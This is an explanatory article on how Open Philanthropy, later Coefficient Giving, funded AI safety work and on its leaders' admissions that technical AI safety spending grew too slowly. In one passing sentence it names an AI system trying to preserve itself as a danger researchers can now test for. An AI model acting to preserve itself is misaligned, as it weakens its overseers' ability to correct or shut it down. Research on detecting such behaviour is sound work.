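# Funders' admissions that AI safety spending started too slowly

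## Who paid for AI safety work, and how were the grants decided?

In March 2025 Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Open Philanthropy, conceded in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the organisation had been too slow to expand its spending on technical AI safety research. This is research on making AI systems behave as intended and on measuring their dangers. Open Philanthropy, an American organisation that researches and recommends charitable grants, has been the largest philanthropic funder of work on the dangers of advanced AI. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It also funded AI policy work and training programmes, which Berger's concession did not cover.

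### Whose money it was

Most of the money Open Philanthropy gave away came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The foundation has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna. She recalls that when the couple began thinking seriously about giving, most people told them to follow their passions, which didn't help them much. So they teamed up with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, on a research project that other donors could one day use too, and the project grew into Open Philanthropy. Other donors were slow to join, and in 2024 they accounted for about 15% of the funds the organisation raised or directed.

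Formally, Open Philanthropy only advises on grants that others fund. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, wrote that the organisation is not a foundation and does not ultimately control what happens to Tuna's and Moskovitz's fortune. In the very early days, getting a grant approved meant sending Tuna an email. Staff later made many decisions on their own, but by 2024 the couple, especially Tuna, were taking a larger part again. The adviser and the owners of the money are also less separate than the legal form suggests. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists Tuna as chair, and Moskovitz and Berger as members, of the board that governs the company whose staff investigate and recommend the grants.

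Either side can slow the spending. The owners decide how fast to spend the fortune, which causes to fund, and how much of their own attention to give. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of sub-causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and would by default stop entering new ones. The reason it gave was its leaders' capacity rather than money. Every new cause took time and energy that they had not planned for. Good Ventures said the decision was its own and not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and acknowledged that significant opportunities would probably go unfunded as a result.

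A funder's staff can recommend only grants they have found and investigated. Grantmaking capacity is the number of grants they can find, investigate and approve in a given time, and a funder with billions of dollars can still have too little of it.

Sometimes the two causes are hard to distinguish. Berger's 2024 review describes a case from outside AI. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy was about to start looking for someone to lead a programme on lead poisoning and similar public health problems. It held off because staff were still deciding how to recommend that Tuna and Moskovitz divide the money between global health and global catastrophic risks, and nobody knew what budget would be left. The programme got its budget line six months later. Berger counts the delay as a mistake. An outsider looking only at the published grants during those months could not have told whether the staff were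 being cautious or the owners had yet to commit the money.

### From idea to payment

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy described a grant process with four stages. It did not normally take applications, so in the first stage an investigator, often the programme officer for that field, held a phone call of about an hour with the potential grantee and then worked out a proposal with them. This investigation typically took one to three months, though a small or urgent grant could take a week and a large or complicated one more than six months. In the second stage, the investigator wrote up the case and senior leaders decided, usually within two weeks, whether to give "conditional approval". In the third, Open Philanthropy formally recommended the grant to the body that would pay for it, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which ran the legal checks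 and made the final decision. In 2023 the median time from this point to payment was 25 days for American nonprofits and 52 for universities. In the fourth stage, after payment, Open Philanthropy checked in occasionally and carried out another investigation if the grantee wanted more money.

These times add up to roughly two to four months for an ordinary grant to an American nonprofit. That delay alone cannot explain years of low spending. It matters more how many investigations the staff can run at once and how ready they are to start one.

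The owners hardly ever turned down a finished recommendation. Of more than 3,500 grants that Open Philanthropy had formally recommended since it began, over 99.5% went ahead, and most of the exceptions were cancellations at the grantee's request. But this figure covers only grants that staff had already decided to recommend, so it is weaker evidence of staff independence than it seems. An investigator who knows that the owners don't want to fund a subject is unlikely to spend three months on it.

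Programme officers therefore held much of the power. Helen Toner, in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, described the "50/40/10 rule" that Open Philanthropy had adopted by March 2017. For at least half of an officer's grantmaking, senior staff had to understand the case and agree with it. For up to 40%, they only had to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% needed neither, only basic checks for risk. Toner argued that a few well-informed people can make bets that a larger committee would never follow. I infer from the design that it also makes funding depend on individuals. If a field has no trusted officer, or has one who thinks little of the available projects, it will receive little money.

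Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* now lists five stages, because an investigator usually has to get senior colleagues to sign off on "strong interest" before the full investigation starts. The organisation changed the approval process for its 2025 call for technical AI safety proposals so that the team could move faster.

### The bar a grant has to clear

Senior staff judge a proposal against a cost-effectiveness bar, the minimum good per dollar that a grant must be expected to do. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) explains that an extra dollar should do about as much good in one field as in any other, and that the funder should move money to wherever it would do more. A project above the bar gets the money; otherwise, the funder does better to keep it for something else or for later.

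For global health grants, Open Philanthropy wanted each dollar to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or about one extra year of healthy life for every $50. AI safety has no comparable numerical standard, because nobody can measure how much a research grant lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Coefficient Giving (2025) explains that for such causes, staff rely more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking proposals against one another.

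The bar for AI grants is largely a matter of judgement, which makes it hard to tell whether a funder spent too little. A funder with money left over may have found few projects worth paying for because there were few, or because it underrated the field. In the second case, it underspent even though it followed its own rule.

The value of an additional dollar also depends on how much other funders give. Where it lacks clear data, Open Philanthropy assumes that the good done in a field grows with the logarithm of total funding. The value of an additional dollar is then inversely proportional to that total, so if half the expected funding disappears, an additional dollar does twice as much good.

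### Three kinds of AI grant

Technical grants pay for research on AI systems. Some go to interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model, and others to tests of whether AI could help someone carry out a cyberattack or create a pandemic. Policy and governance grants support think tanks, work on safety standards, and groups such as Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI progress. Field-building grants, which Open Philanthropy calls "capacity building", pay for courses, fellowships, career advice and conferences. They are meant to raise the field's absorptive capacity, the amount of money its people and organisations can use well in a given time.

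Early grants tended to go to academic research, new institutions and training. Berger and Oehlsen explain in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that there were few obvious things to fund in 2015 and a great deal of uncertainty. As late as 2020, Luke Muehlhauser, who directs the AI governance and policy programme, could not say whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would make a catastrophe more or less likely.

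One of these bets was a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a side project of some students connected with Stanford. It became MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows.

MATS trains technical researchers, but Berger's 2025 review treats research mentorship as part of capacity building. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* acknowledges that many projects do some technical work and some capacity building. A total for "technical AI safety" can therefore leave out a lot of money that supported technical work.

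### From 2015 to the new name

Berger and Holden Karnofsky were among the founders of Open Philanthropy, which began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs. It took up AI in 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested. An early grant to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, supported the first dedicated round of academic grants in the field. In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within twenty years. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

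In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became a second very large funder, giving through the FTX Future Fund to some of the same organisations Open Philanthropy supported. FTX collapsed that November and its fraud came to light. The Future Fund collapsed too, leaving grantees without money they had planned on. Open Philanthropy helped some of them and raised its standard for this kind of grant.

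Karnofsky stepped down as co-chief executive in July 2023 to work on AI risk full-time. Berger, who had been co-chief executive since 2021 and overseen the global health side, became sole chief executive. In 2023 Open Philanthropy also changed the name of its portfolio covering AI, pandemics and related field-building from "longtermism" to "global catastrophic risks". The organisation became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and turned its programme areas into funds that other donors can join. Most of the money still came from the same couple. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that their fortune supplied most of the $7 billion given away so far.

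A few other longtermist funders, which give to protect the long-run future, also supported AI safety work. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has given mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks a group of recommenders to assess applications. The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations to make grants to people and small projects. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announced the older fund's closure and its AI-focused successor. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, received early operating money from Open Philanthropy, so it was never a wholly separate source of support.

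### What a funder might be admitting

"We were too slow" can be an admission about scale, timing or strategy. An admission about scale concedes that the funder gave too little in a given period. For example, the director of a foundation that gave $4 million in 2021 might later say that $10 million worth of good projects had been waiting that year. An admission about timing concedes that growth should have begun earlier. The director might think the $30 million budget of 2024 was about right, but wish the build-up to it had started in 2019 instead of 2022. An admission about strategy concedes faults in the choice of grants, the staffing or the way of deciding. The director might accept the totals, but regret having sent nearly all the money to university laboratories when small nonprofits would have used it better.

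A funder can start early and still spend too little. Suppose one funder makes its first grant in 2015 and gives $2 million every year through 2024, or $20 million in all. Another gives nothing until 2021, then gives $5 million, $15 million, $45 million and $135 million over four years, or $200 million in all. The second gave ten times as much and may have no reason to regret its 2024 budget, but it still has to explain why it gave nothing before 2021. A mistake of strategy can also appear in the accounts as too little spending, for example when a funder fails to hire anyone to run a programme.

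In the 2025 review, Berger calls the organisation's early view of AI, and the field-building that followed from it, prescient, but regrets the slow pace on technical research in the years just before 2025. Both judgements can be right, and neither is an admission that the whole AI programme had been too small since 2015.

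## What exactly have Open Philanthropy's leaders conceded?

Nearly all the concessions come from Alexander Berger, in the annual reviews he wrote each March from 2024 to 2026. In 2024 he regretted hiring too slowly for work on catastrophic risks, and in 2025 he regretted spending too slowly on technical AI safety research. In 2026 he briefly mentioned the slow spending again and added some remarks about his own past doubts. Holden Karnofsky made an older statement about how long he took to see AI as a serious danger.

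### Karnofsky on noticing the problem late

Karnofsky first heard the case for worrying about advanced AI in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, but he didn't accept that the risk was real until early 2015. He wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that philanthropy depends on many judgement calls, and he explained his judgement about AI risk at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

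He had assumed that if the argument were sound, experts in computer science would endorse it. Few did, so he guessed that they had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to engage. In 2012 he published a long case against supporting MIRI, the small research institute that was pressing the argument. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues mostly had no concrete reasons for dismissing the danger and just weren't interested in it. The warm reception of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and reports from a conference on AI risk, persuaded him that the experts had no strong counterarguments.

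Karnofsky hoped to "recognize it faster" the next time such a cause came up. He planned to give less weight to a lack of expert endorsements and spend more time on arguments that sound strange. But he didn't call the delay a mistake in the sense that he could easily have changed his mind sooner. It didn't feel that way to him, though he acknowledged that he had no good way to check.

All this happened before Open Philanthropy had an AI programme, so it isn't an admission about the programme's spending. Karnofsky didn't promise large sums even after he changed his mind. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he announced a larger "bet" on AI that year than on any other field, but not necessarily a larger budget. Open Philanthropy wasn't sure it would find very large grants to make.

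### March 2024: "hired too slowly"

In the March 2024 review, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had "hired too slowly" for its whole global catastrophic risks portfolio, not only for AI. Between 2019 and 2022, the portfolio's grantmaking grew more than sevenfold while the number of programme staff only doubled, so by 2022 each staff member was handling about three and a half times as much money.

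The portfolio grew quickly, increasing sevenfold in three years. The damage Berger describes came afterwards, when public concern about AI rose and staff could not take up all the opportunities that came with it. Some good projects must have waited or gone without money, mostly between 2022 and early 2024, but he doesn't name any or say how many there were.

Berger was also unhappy about the lack of new leaders. Until January 2024, the four most senior people on the catastrophic risks side had all been at Open Philanthropy for at least five years, and three of them for at least eight. He thought this reflected well on Karnofsky's early recruiting, but also suggested that the organisation had made too little room for others to lead. He almost missed hiring Howie Lempel, who was running the whole portfolio by the time of the review, and only learned that Lempel might be available because Luke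 Muehlhauser mentioned it. In Berger's defence, so few funders had worked on these risks that there were few experienced people to hire.

His remedy was to hire more aggressively at every level. Ten to fifteen recruits were about to join, and he hoped the team would soon be "catching up" with the opportunities. He worried that most of the recruits would be junior, so he planned to put more effort into finding senior people. A year later he still cited the difficulty of senior hiring.

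In 2024, Berger wanted to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, but only if staff could find enough projects above a cost-effectiveness bar that Open Philanthropy had raised after FTX collapsed. He estimated that the set of projects above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year, though perhaps more slowly of late. At 50% a year it would double in about twenty months, so doubling the budget over a few years was a fairly cautious plan. Berger did not say that the AI budget had been too small, and his plan doesn't suggest that he thought the organisation's spending had fallen far behind.

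In the same review, Berger wrote that "we should have done more sooner" about lead poisoning, a line that could easily be mistaken for the AI admission. By his account, staff had considered lead as a possible cause area since 2019, and a report they commissioned came out in 2021. They then held back because GiveWell was already making grants in the field and seemed to have it covered. Open Philanthropy made only three lead-related grants over the next two and a half years before committing itself properly. Berger thought each decision had seemed reasonable on its own, but that together they made a "painfully long delay".

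He drew a general lesson from the lead case about "mistakes of omission", which he expected to become more tempting as the organisation grew. The lesson could apply to AI too, but he didn't apply it there. When he discussed AI in that review, he was glad of an "early start".

Berger also regretted one grant that Open Philanthropy did make, which helped buy Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford, for the community working on catastrophic risks. He wished he had objected, because the purchase made that community look self-serving. It troubled him less that the grant would no longer meet Open Philanthropy's bar for funding. He argued that if all of a funder's grants still look good after its expected funding halves, it was not spending aggressively enough before. This is a useful test of whether a funder has been too timid, but he did not apply it to the AI programme.

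### March 2025: "too slow"

A year later, Berger said that Open Philanthropy's rate of spending on technical AI safety research, roughly $50 million committed in 2024, "was too slow". He added that the organisation should have been expanding its support more aggressively "earlier" and was "now playing catchup".

Those few words are an admission that $50 million was too little for 2024 and that the growth should have begun sooner. Shortly afterwards Berger added an admission about strategy. Spending had been low partly because of disappointment with earlier technical grants, and he thought that staff "didn't update fast enough" as progress in AI changed what such research could achieve.

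Berger doesn't say how much Open Philanthropy should have spent in 2024. The closest he comes is his remedy, a call for proposals that would give out at least $40 million, and perhaps much more, over the next few months. That call alone would be at least four-fifths as large as the previous year's total technical commitments. He evidently thought the right amount was well above $50 million, but his statement is consistent with either $80 million or $300 million.

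Technical research was also a minority of the AI work Open Philanthropy supported. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and field-building together. Berger's $50 million for technical research is about 30% of that. Apart from a remark about security staff, he doesn't say whether the other 70% was too little.

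Even the $50 million may overstate what went to making AI systems safer. The technical team spent roughly $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do. If the total includes that money, only about half was left for everything else, including interpretability and attempts to make AI systems behave as intended.

"Earlier" is the vaguest word in the admission. Berger's reasoning points to a date later than 2015, though someone who thinks Open Philanthropy neglected AI safety from the start could read the word as going back that far. He thought technical research had become more fruitful partly because language models had become much more capable. Researchers could now look for long-predicted dangers, such as an AI system trying to preserve itself, in existing systems. There was much less to test in 2016, so this argument gives little reason to wish the technical budget had been much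 larger then.

The March 2026 letter helps to date the end of the slow period. Writing for Coefficient Giving, Berger said staff saw in early 2025 that the main obstacles to technical progress had shifted from a lack of useful research approaches to a lack of money and people. If they should have seen this sooner, the years he regrets are probably 2023 and 2024, and perhaps 2022. This is an inference, because Berger has never named a year.

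He conceded that Open Philanthropy should have spent more, given the evidence it had, but he did not claim that the extra spending would have worked. He wrote that it "remains to be seen" how the expansion will turn out.

### Information security, and the speed of the whole fortune

In another, less noticed admission in March 2025, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had "probably been too slow" to hire dedicated staff for AI information security, which means protecting AI systems from theft and tampering. In recent years nobody at the organisation had clearly been in charge of it. One aim of this work is to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, since anyone who has them can run the model.

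The staff at least had a reason to hold back on technical research, because earlier grants had disappointed them, but Berger gives no such reason for information security. He says that Open Philanthropy recognised its importance early on, but it still put no one in charge of the work, even though it relied on programme officers to find grants.

The admission is about staffing, so it belongs under strategy. Berger gave no figure for what the organisation spent or should have spent. By March 2025 the organisation had made a number of grants in the field, and he said it planned to put more dedicated effort into this work, but he did not announce a new post or a budget.

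He then raised a much larger question, whether Open Philanthropy should advise Good Ventures to spend "significantly faster" as transformative AI seemed to be getting closer. He called it central but left it open, writing that the answer would depend in large part on whether staff could find projects able to absorb the money quickly and use it well.

This is not a further admission, because a funder that thinks it gave too little to technical research may think it should have moved money from something else, rather than spent more overall. Berger wrote in the same review that Good Ventures was approaching the pace it needed to spend the whole fortune within its founders' lifetimes. That plan might still be too slow if the decisive years for AI come soon, and in March 2025 he had not made up his mind.

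### March 2026: a "slow start"

In the next annual letter, written for Coefficient Giving, Berger reduced the admission to a subordinate clause. He wrote that the technical AI safety team "rose to meet the urgency of the moment" after the "slow start" he had discussed a year before. Most of the passage is about the recovery, which he credited to the call for proposals and a quicker way of approving its grants. He reported that technical spending more than tripled in 2025.

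"Slow start" is milder than "too slow", and slightly misleading because it suggests the team was new. Peter Favaloro took over the technical portfolio only in late 2024, but Ajeya Cotra had managed it before him. Open Philanthropy had been funding technical research for years, but was slow to expand it. The letter's admission covers no period or kind of work that Berger's had not already covered. The letter also gives the 2024 total as $46 million rather than roughly $50 million, which doesn't affect the argument.

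During his years on the global health side, Berger was glad that colleagues were working on AI, but "initially skeptical" that the work was as important or as tractable as they believed. At the start of each of the last few years, he half expected rapid progress in AI to slow down, but it didn't. People who had expected very capable AI to arrive soon turned out to be much better forecasters than he was.

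Berger concedes only that his forecasts were wrong. He doesn't say that his scepticism as chief executive kept the AI budget down, and the dates support that idea only in part. He had sole charge only for the last year and a half of the period he seems to regret. Before that, Karnofsky, who was no longer a sceptic, had led the organisation alone or jointly with him. Even while in sole charge, Berger was moving towards his colleagues' view, since he wrote in the March 2024 review that recent advances had made him rate the risks as more important. His doubts may still have affected spending in 2023 and 2024.

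### How the same work can be "prescient"

Berger has praised the early AI work at least as often as he has criticised its pace. The March 2025 review described it as "very prescient" only a few paragraphs before the admission, and the March 2026 letter has a passage on how early bets "compound", with AI safety as a leading example. In an interview that Smith published in September 2026, Berger said that the early AI bets had "aged really well" and looked "quite prescient". He didn't mention having been slow, but the interview was edited for length, so we can't conclude much from that.

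The praise is mostly for field-building, such as the 2019 grant to MATS, while the regret is about technical research in later years, after a period when Berger and his colleagues thought their technical grants had done rather badly. Open Philanthropy could have been right to fund field-building and still have been too slow to fund the research that followed.

But if the early grants compounded so well, why not wish for more of them? Berger's account in Coefficient Giving's letter only partly answers this. He says the field was at first short of talented people and clear ideas about what to do, so there would have been little for extra money to fund. That is plausible for 2015 but less convincing for 2019, when one small grant was enough to get MATS going and there may have been other student projects just as cheap. MATS was also picked out as a success afterwards, and Berger himself says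 that many of the best grantees didn't look special at the time, so its success doesn't show how a larger batch of such grants would have done.

Where the statements appeared may also matter. Berger made his admissions about AI in annual reviews, which are long and mostly reach people who already follow the organisation. After the organisation changed its name in November 2025, he wrote an article for other philanthropists in Stanford Social Innovation Review. He said there that some of the organisation's "largest regrets" were not investing in neglected areas sooner. His example was again lead poisoning. Just before that, he described AI safety as an early investment with a surprisingly large return.

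Each annual review also invites readers to apply for jobs, which makes "we hired too slowly" a comfortable admission. The admission about technical spending is more credible because it was harder for Berger to make, since he was conceding that the organisation had misjudged a field in which it was supposed to be the expert.

### The admissions sorted

The table lists each concession separately because Berger made several in March 2025. It omits his remarks about his own scepticism because he does not connect them with any grant or budget.

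| Speaker | Date | Period covered | Work covered | Remedy proposed | Kind of admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, for Open Philanthropy | September 2016 | 2007 to 2015 | Recognising AI risk as a cause | Take strange arguments seriously sooner | None of the three: not about spending |
| Berger | March 2024 | 2019 to early 2024 | Staffing for all global catastrophic risks | Hire faster and find more senior people | Strategy |
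| Berger | March 2025 | 2024 | Technical AI safety research | Call for proposals worth at least $40 million | Scale |
| Berger | March 2025 | "Earlier", with no start date | Technical AI safety research | The same call, run by a larger team | Timing |
| Berger | March 2025 | No dates | Judging the returns to technical research | None beyond the expansion | Strategy |
| Berger | March 2025 | "Recent years" | Staffing for AI information security | More dedicated effort | Strategy |
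| Berger, for Coefficient Giving | March 2026 | Before the 2025 expansion | Technical AI safety research | Call for proposals and quicker approval, both already in use | Timing |

Only one row is an admission about scale, and it covers a single year of a single kind of work.

### What they have not conceded

Berger has been less specific about AI than about lead poisoning. For lead, he gave the year when staff first considered the cause, the number of grants they made while they hesitated, and the decisions that delayed them. He hasn't given a starting year for AI or a sum the organisation should have spent, nor has he named a decision he would now reverse or a project that suffered because the money came late. An outsider can't work out from his statements how large the shortfall was.

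He has not criticised the pace of the AI programme's first years either. The only year before 2020 he mentions in his admissions is 2019, as the baseline for the sevenfold growth.

Berger has conceded nothing about the pace of governance and policy grants. He comes closest in the March 2025 review, where he calls progress on policy in 2024 "disappointing". California's governor had vetoed an AI safety bill, and an organised lobby had formed against regulation. Berger admitted that he had not predicted how strong this opposition would be, and he wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped. These remarks concern foresight and tactics, and the second suggests, if anything, that some advocates pushed too hard, not that they had too little money. Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) did use the word "slow", but to describe governments and civil society.

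His colleagues have said even less. The *Urgently Scaling* post of September 2026 is by the person who had led AI and biosecurity grantmaking for the previous eighteen months, apparently Emily Oehlsen, the organisation's president. She says her team has cut steps "that were adding delay" and that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. So the old process was slower than it had to be, but she doesn't say that the delay harmed the field. She also argues that money is worth more to an organisation today than in two years, because hiring and planning take time. The same was presumably true in 2022, though she applies the argument only to the future. She says that Muehlhauser, Claire Zabel and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the biosecurity programme, had done "prescient work". Neither Muehlhauser nor Zabel appears to have said publicly whether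 the organisation spent too slowly.

Karnofsky again discussed related questions in July 2025, while working at the AI company Anthropic. He said in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that the case for donating to AI work was "getting stronger", because there was now so much more to do. He also recalled being told, while he was building GiveWell, that spending time on it would be "completely nuts" for anyone who understood AI. He didn't think that criticism had held up, because he believed GiveWell's success had also helped AI safety.

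## Why did the money go out slowly?

In March 2025 Berger gave two main reasons why Open Philanthropy had not expanded its technical AI safety grants sooner. It had trouble hiring qualified senior people, and staff were disappointed with what earlier technical grants had achieved. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the technical programme before Peter Favaloro, has since given another reason, which was her decision to study research directions closely before funding them. In 2022 Open Philanthropy also lost a large part of its assets and badly misjudged how much FTX would give.

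### The technical team loses its people

Open Philanthropy once had a small team for technical grants, which Daniel Dewey led at first. Catherine Olsson had joined by about 2019, and by 2020 or 2021 she and Dewey worked under Nick Beckstead, with Asya Bergal working half-time. In 2021 Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead all left for other jobs. Cotra describes this history in *New roles on my team* (2023), a post she wrote to attract applicants.

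For more than a year afterwards, the programme had no regular leader. Karnofsky handled the larger grants, such as those to Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, while Bergal handled the smaller ones. Then Karnofsky moved on to other work, and Bergal began working full-time on field-building. Cotra told 80,000 Hours in February 2026 that everyone who had worked on the portfolio had left it by the time she considered taking it on. Some had gone to the FTX Foundation, Bankman-Fried's charity.

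Interest in AI safety rose quickly in the months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when Open Philanthropy had just one person, Cotra, working mainly on technical research grants. She had begun making grants that autumn and was running the programme by late January 2023. She recruited one colleague through a private search, then joined a public hiring round that opened in September 2023, with more than 20 posts across all the teams working on catastrophic risks. When a reader asked why this hadn't happened six months or a year earlier, Cotra answered that she had only just started making grants then, and that a combined round was easier to run.

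She already thought spending was too low. In October 2023, seventeen months before Berger's admission, she wrote in *New roles on my team* that technical giving was "far away from where it should be at equilibrium". She estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical grants in 2022 and that she had recommended a similar amount so far in 2023. She thought that with more staff the figure could "pretty readily double or more".

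Open Philanthropy struggled to hire. It looked for a senior outsider with long experience of technical AI safety, but Berger reports that the search failed, and Favaloro took over in late 2024. Earlier that year, when a reader complained that the planned AI spending was far too cautious, Open Philanthropy replied that the rate was low mainly because it lacked staff capacity. It said it was putting great effort into hiring but still not finding as many qualified candidates as it wanted.

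Favaloro gave much the same explanation in a forum comment, written before he opened the call for proposals that was running by March 2025. He wrote that technical grantmaking had been "too bottlenecked" over the previous year or two by the capacity to make grants, which depended in part on hiring technical grantmakers. But he added that when staff tried to find out which opportunities they were missing, they were "somewhat surprised" at how few excellent projects were ready for funding.

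The caveat counts against the idea that many excellent projects were waiting for money. But a project is ready only once somebody has assembled a team and written a plan, and people may not bother if they believe the largest funder has nobody free to read it. Applicants had a different impression of this period, and in autumn 2023 several people working in the field thought money for AI safety was very tight. Cotra replied that she would be excited to fund many kinds of project, including some new organisations, but warned that founders wouldn't necessarily find it easy to get money from her.

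There is some direct evidence that good projects went unfunded because of the shortage. A grantmaker who left the AI governance team in early 2026, after two and a half years, recalled regularly seeing proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund. His colleagues turned some of them down or left them in the queue too long, mostly because nobody had time to assess them properly. He worked on policy grants, so his account doesn't show how many technical proposals were rejected or delayed for the same reason.

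### The crash of 2022

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by roughly half during 2022, largely because Moskovitz still held a lot of Meta stock. By March 2024, Berger wrote, they had recovered to about 25% below their level at the end of 2021.

After FTX collapsed in November 2022, Karnofsky (2022) announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that Open Philanthropy would pause most new funding commitments for work on catastrophic risks. It would still honour existing commitments, protect its core grantees from damaging disruption, and consider urgent requests, especially small ones that looked very likely to clear a higher bar for funding. Its calls for applications stayed open, but staff put off assessing most of what came in. The pause had ended by early 2023, so it delayed ordinary grants by a few months at most and can't explain a low budget in 2024.

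During those months Open Philanthropy also invited applications from people who had not received money that FTX had promised them. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* did not guarantee support, and staff planned to judge these applicants by the same standard as anyone else. The organisation needed more help, and Cotra had views on technical research. She had never made a grant before, and she made 50 in about six weeks.

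The fifty grants in six weeks, a rate of more than 400 a year, show that Open Philanthropy could pay researchers quickly when its leaders accepted a less thorough investigation. That rate overstates what one person could do in normal times, because the FTX Future Fund had already found these people and decided that they deserved support. Cotra also told 80,000 Hours that she couldn't look into any of the projects very deeply.

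Deciding how much to spend from then on was harder. Staff ranked nearly all the grants that Open Philanthropy had made to reduce catastrophic risks over the previous 18 months, along with some of FTX's, and looked at how far down the list they could afford to go. They estimated that about 55% of Open Philanthropy's own grants, by dollar value, would have cleared the new, higher bar. They still expected total spending to stay level or rise, because the loss of FTX had left so many good projects without a funder.

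To decide how much they could afford, the staff calculated how much yearly spending would use up the money for this work in 20 to 50 years. If the capital earns 5% a year after inflation, a funder can spend about 8% of the starting sum each year for 20 years, or about 5.5% for 50. The staff wanted room to roughly double their spending before it reached the 20-year rate, which meant spending about 4% a year. Spending at 4% would never use up the capital, because it is less than the assumed return.

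Open Philanthropy chose to spend over decades, which makes sense if good projects will be about as valuable in the 2040s as in the 2020s. When it explained the new bar, some readers pointed out that this plan makes much less sense if the decisive years for AI come sooner. The staff expected good projects to multiply faster than the capital over the next few years, which was a reason to keep money back, and their assets had just fallen by half. They called the exercise rough and planned to improve it.

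I doubt the fall in assets held back technical grants much. Open Philanthropy gave away more than $750 million in 2023, and doubling Cotra's $25 million technical budget would have added only about 3% to that. Berger also argued that losing assets should reduce global health spending more than spending on catastrophic risks. Many global health projects are close to the funding bar, so raising it slightly excludes a lot of them. Projects on catastrophic risks vary far more in expected value, and the best ones still clear the higher bar.

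Before FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy predicted that the FTX Future Fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. Berger concedes that it made this prediction "very wrongly, in hindsight". Open Philanthropy could have seen that the forecast was risky without knowing about the fraud. In mid-2022 Forbes put Bankman-Fried's entire fortune at about $24 billion, and most of it depended on the price of cryptocurrency. Tens of billions in grants would have taken nearly all of it, or required it to keep growing.

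This mistaken forecast probably didn't reduce Open Philanthropy's spending in 2022, even though its own money would matter less if someone else was about to give a fortune. Berger remembers that FTX's huge commitments made money look plentiful and lowered Open Philanthropy's standards, which is how he explains the Wytham Abbey grant. But FTX did slow the technical programme, first by hiring away some of its people and then by filling Cotra's first months with emergency work.

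The collapse also gave Open Philanthropy a reason to spend more. Berger estimated that it cut expected future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half, which made each additional dollar more valuable. But he wrote that the expansion in 2023 was "more about staffing than funding", and grants to reduce catastrophic risks didn't increase much.

### Cotra's search for better reasons

Cotra had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2016, mostly writing long reports on questions such as when transformative AI might arrive. She told 80,000 Hours that she kept away from technical grants partly because of how her colleagues chose them. From 2015 to 2022, most decisions depended on whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. She thought that was reasonable, but it left her dissatisfied.

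She wanted a worked-out case for each line of research, explaining which critical problem it addressed, why it might succeed and what would follow if it did. If a critic told her that interpretability had achieved little in four years, she wanted a better answer than that a funder should support a range of things. She held her own research to the same standard, and months of work on it had let her argue with well-informed sceptics on either side.

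When her interviewer suggested that this philosophy clashed with Open Philanthropy's, she said it was in tension only with "making a large volume of grants" in the short term. She also gave the case against her own approach. Forming a view on every research direction takes many conversations and memos, and no money goes out in the meantime. Reasonable people still disagree at the end, so the funder spreads its money across several directions anyway. By this argument, it might as well do that from the start and rely on advisers.

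She answered that the homework changes the details of a decision, sometimes with large effects. Once she understood a subject, she could help researchers find the most useful version of an idea and design a grant with them instead of waiting for a proposal. She suspected there were other benefits but admitted they were "nebulous" and that she might not be great at defending them.

In practice Cotra compromised. She dealt with renewals, and with people the organisation already knew, fairly quickly and by the old rules of thumb. Most of her deeper work went into tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer rather than only answering questions. Nobody knew at the time how soon agents would become useful or dangerous, and she wanted early warning.

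In late 2023 she opened a call for proposals that was much narrower than Open Philanthropy's earlier technical calls. She described the properties of a good test, gave examples of good and less good ones, and designed the application form to get the facts she needed. Above all, she pressed applicants to make their tasks harder and more realistic. The call led to $25 million in grants. A broader companion call, for evidence of AI's effects on the world, led to another $2–3 million.

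Cotra was "pretty happy" with the result, but she acknowledged that a sceptic could say she might have put in far less effort, funded "twice as much volume in grants" across ten areas, and picked the easy opportunities in each. She didn't say the sceptic would be right, but her concession means that a good part of the low spending may have come from how she worked rather than from a lack of staff.

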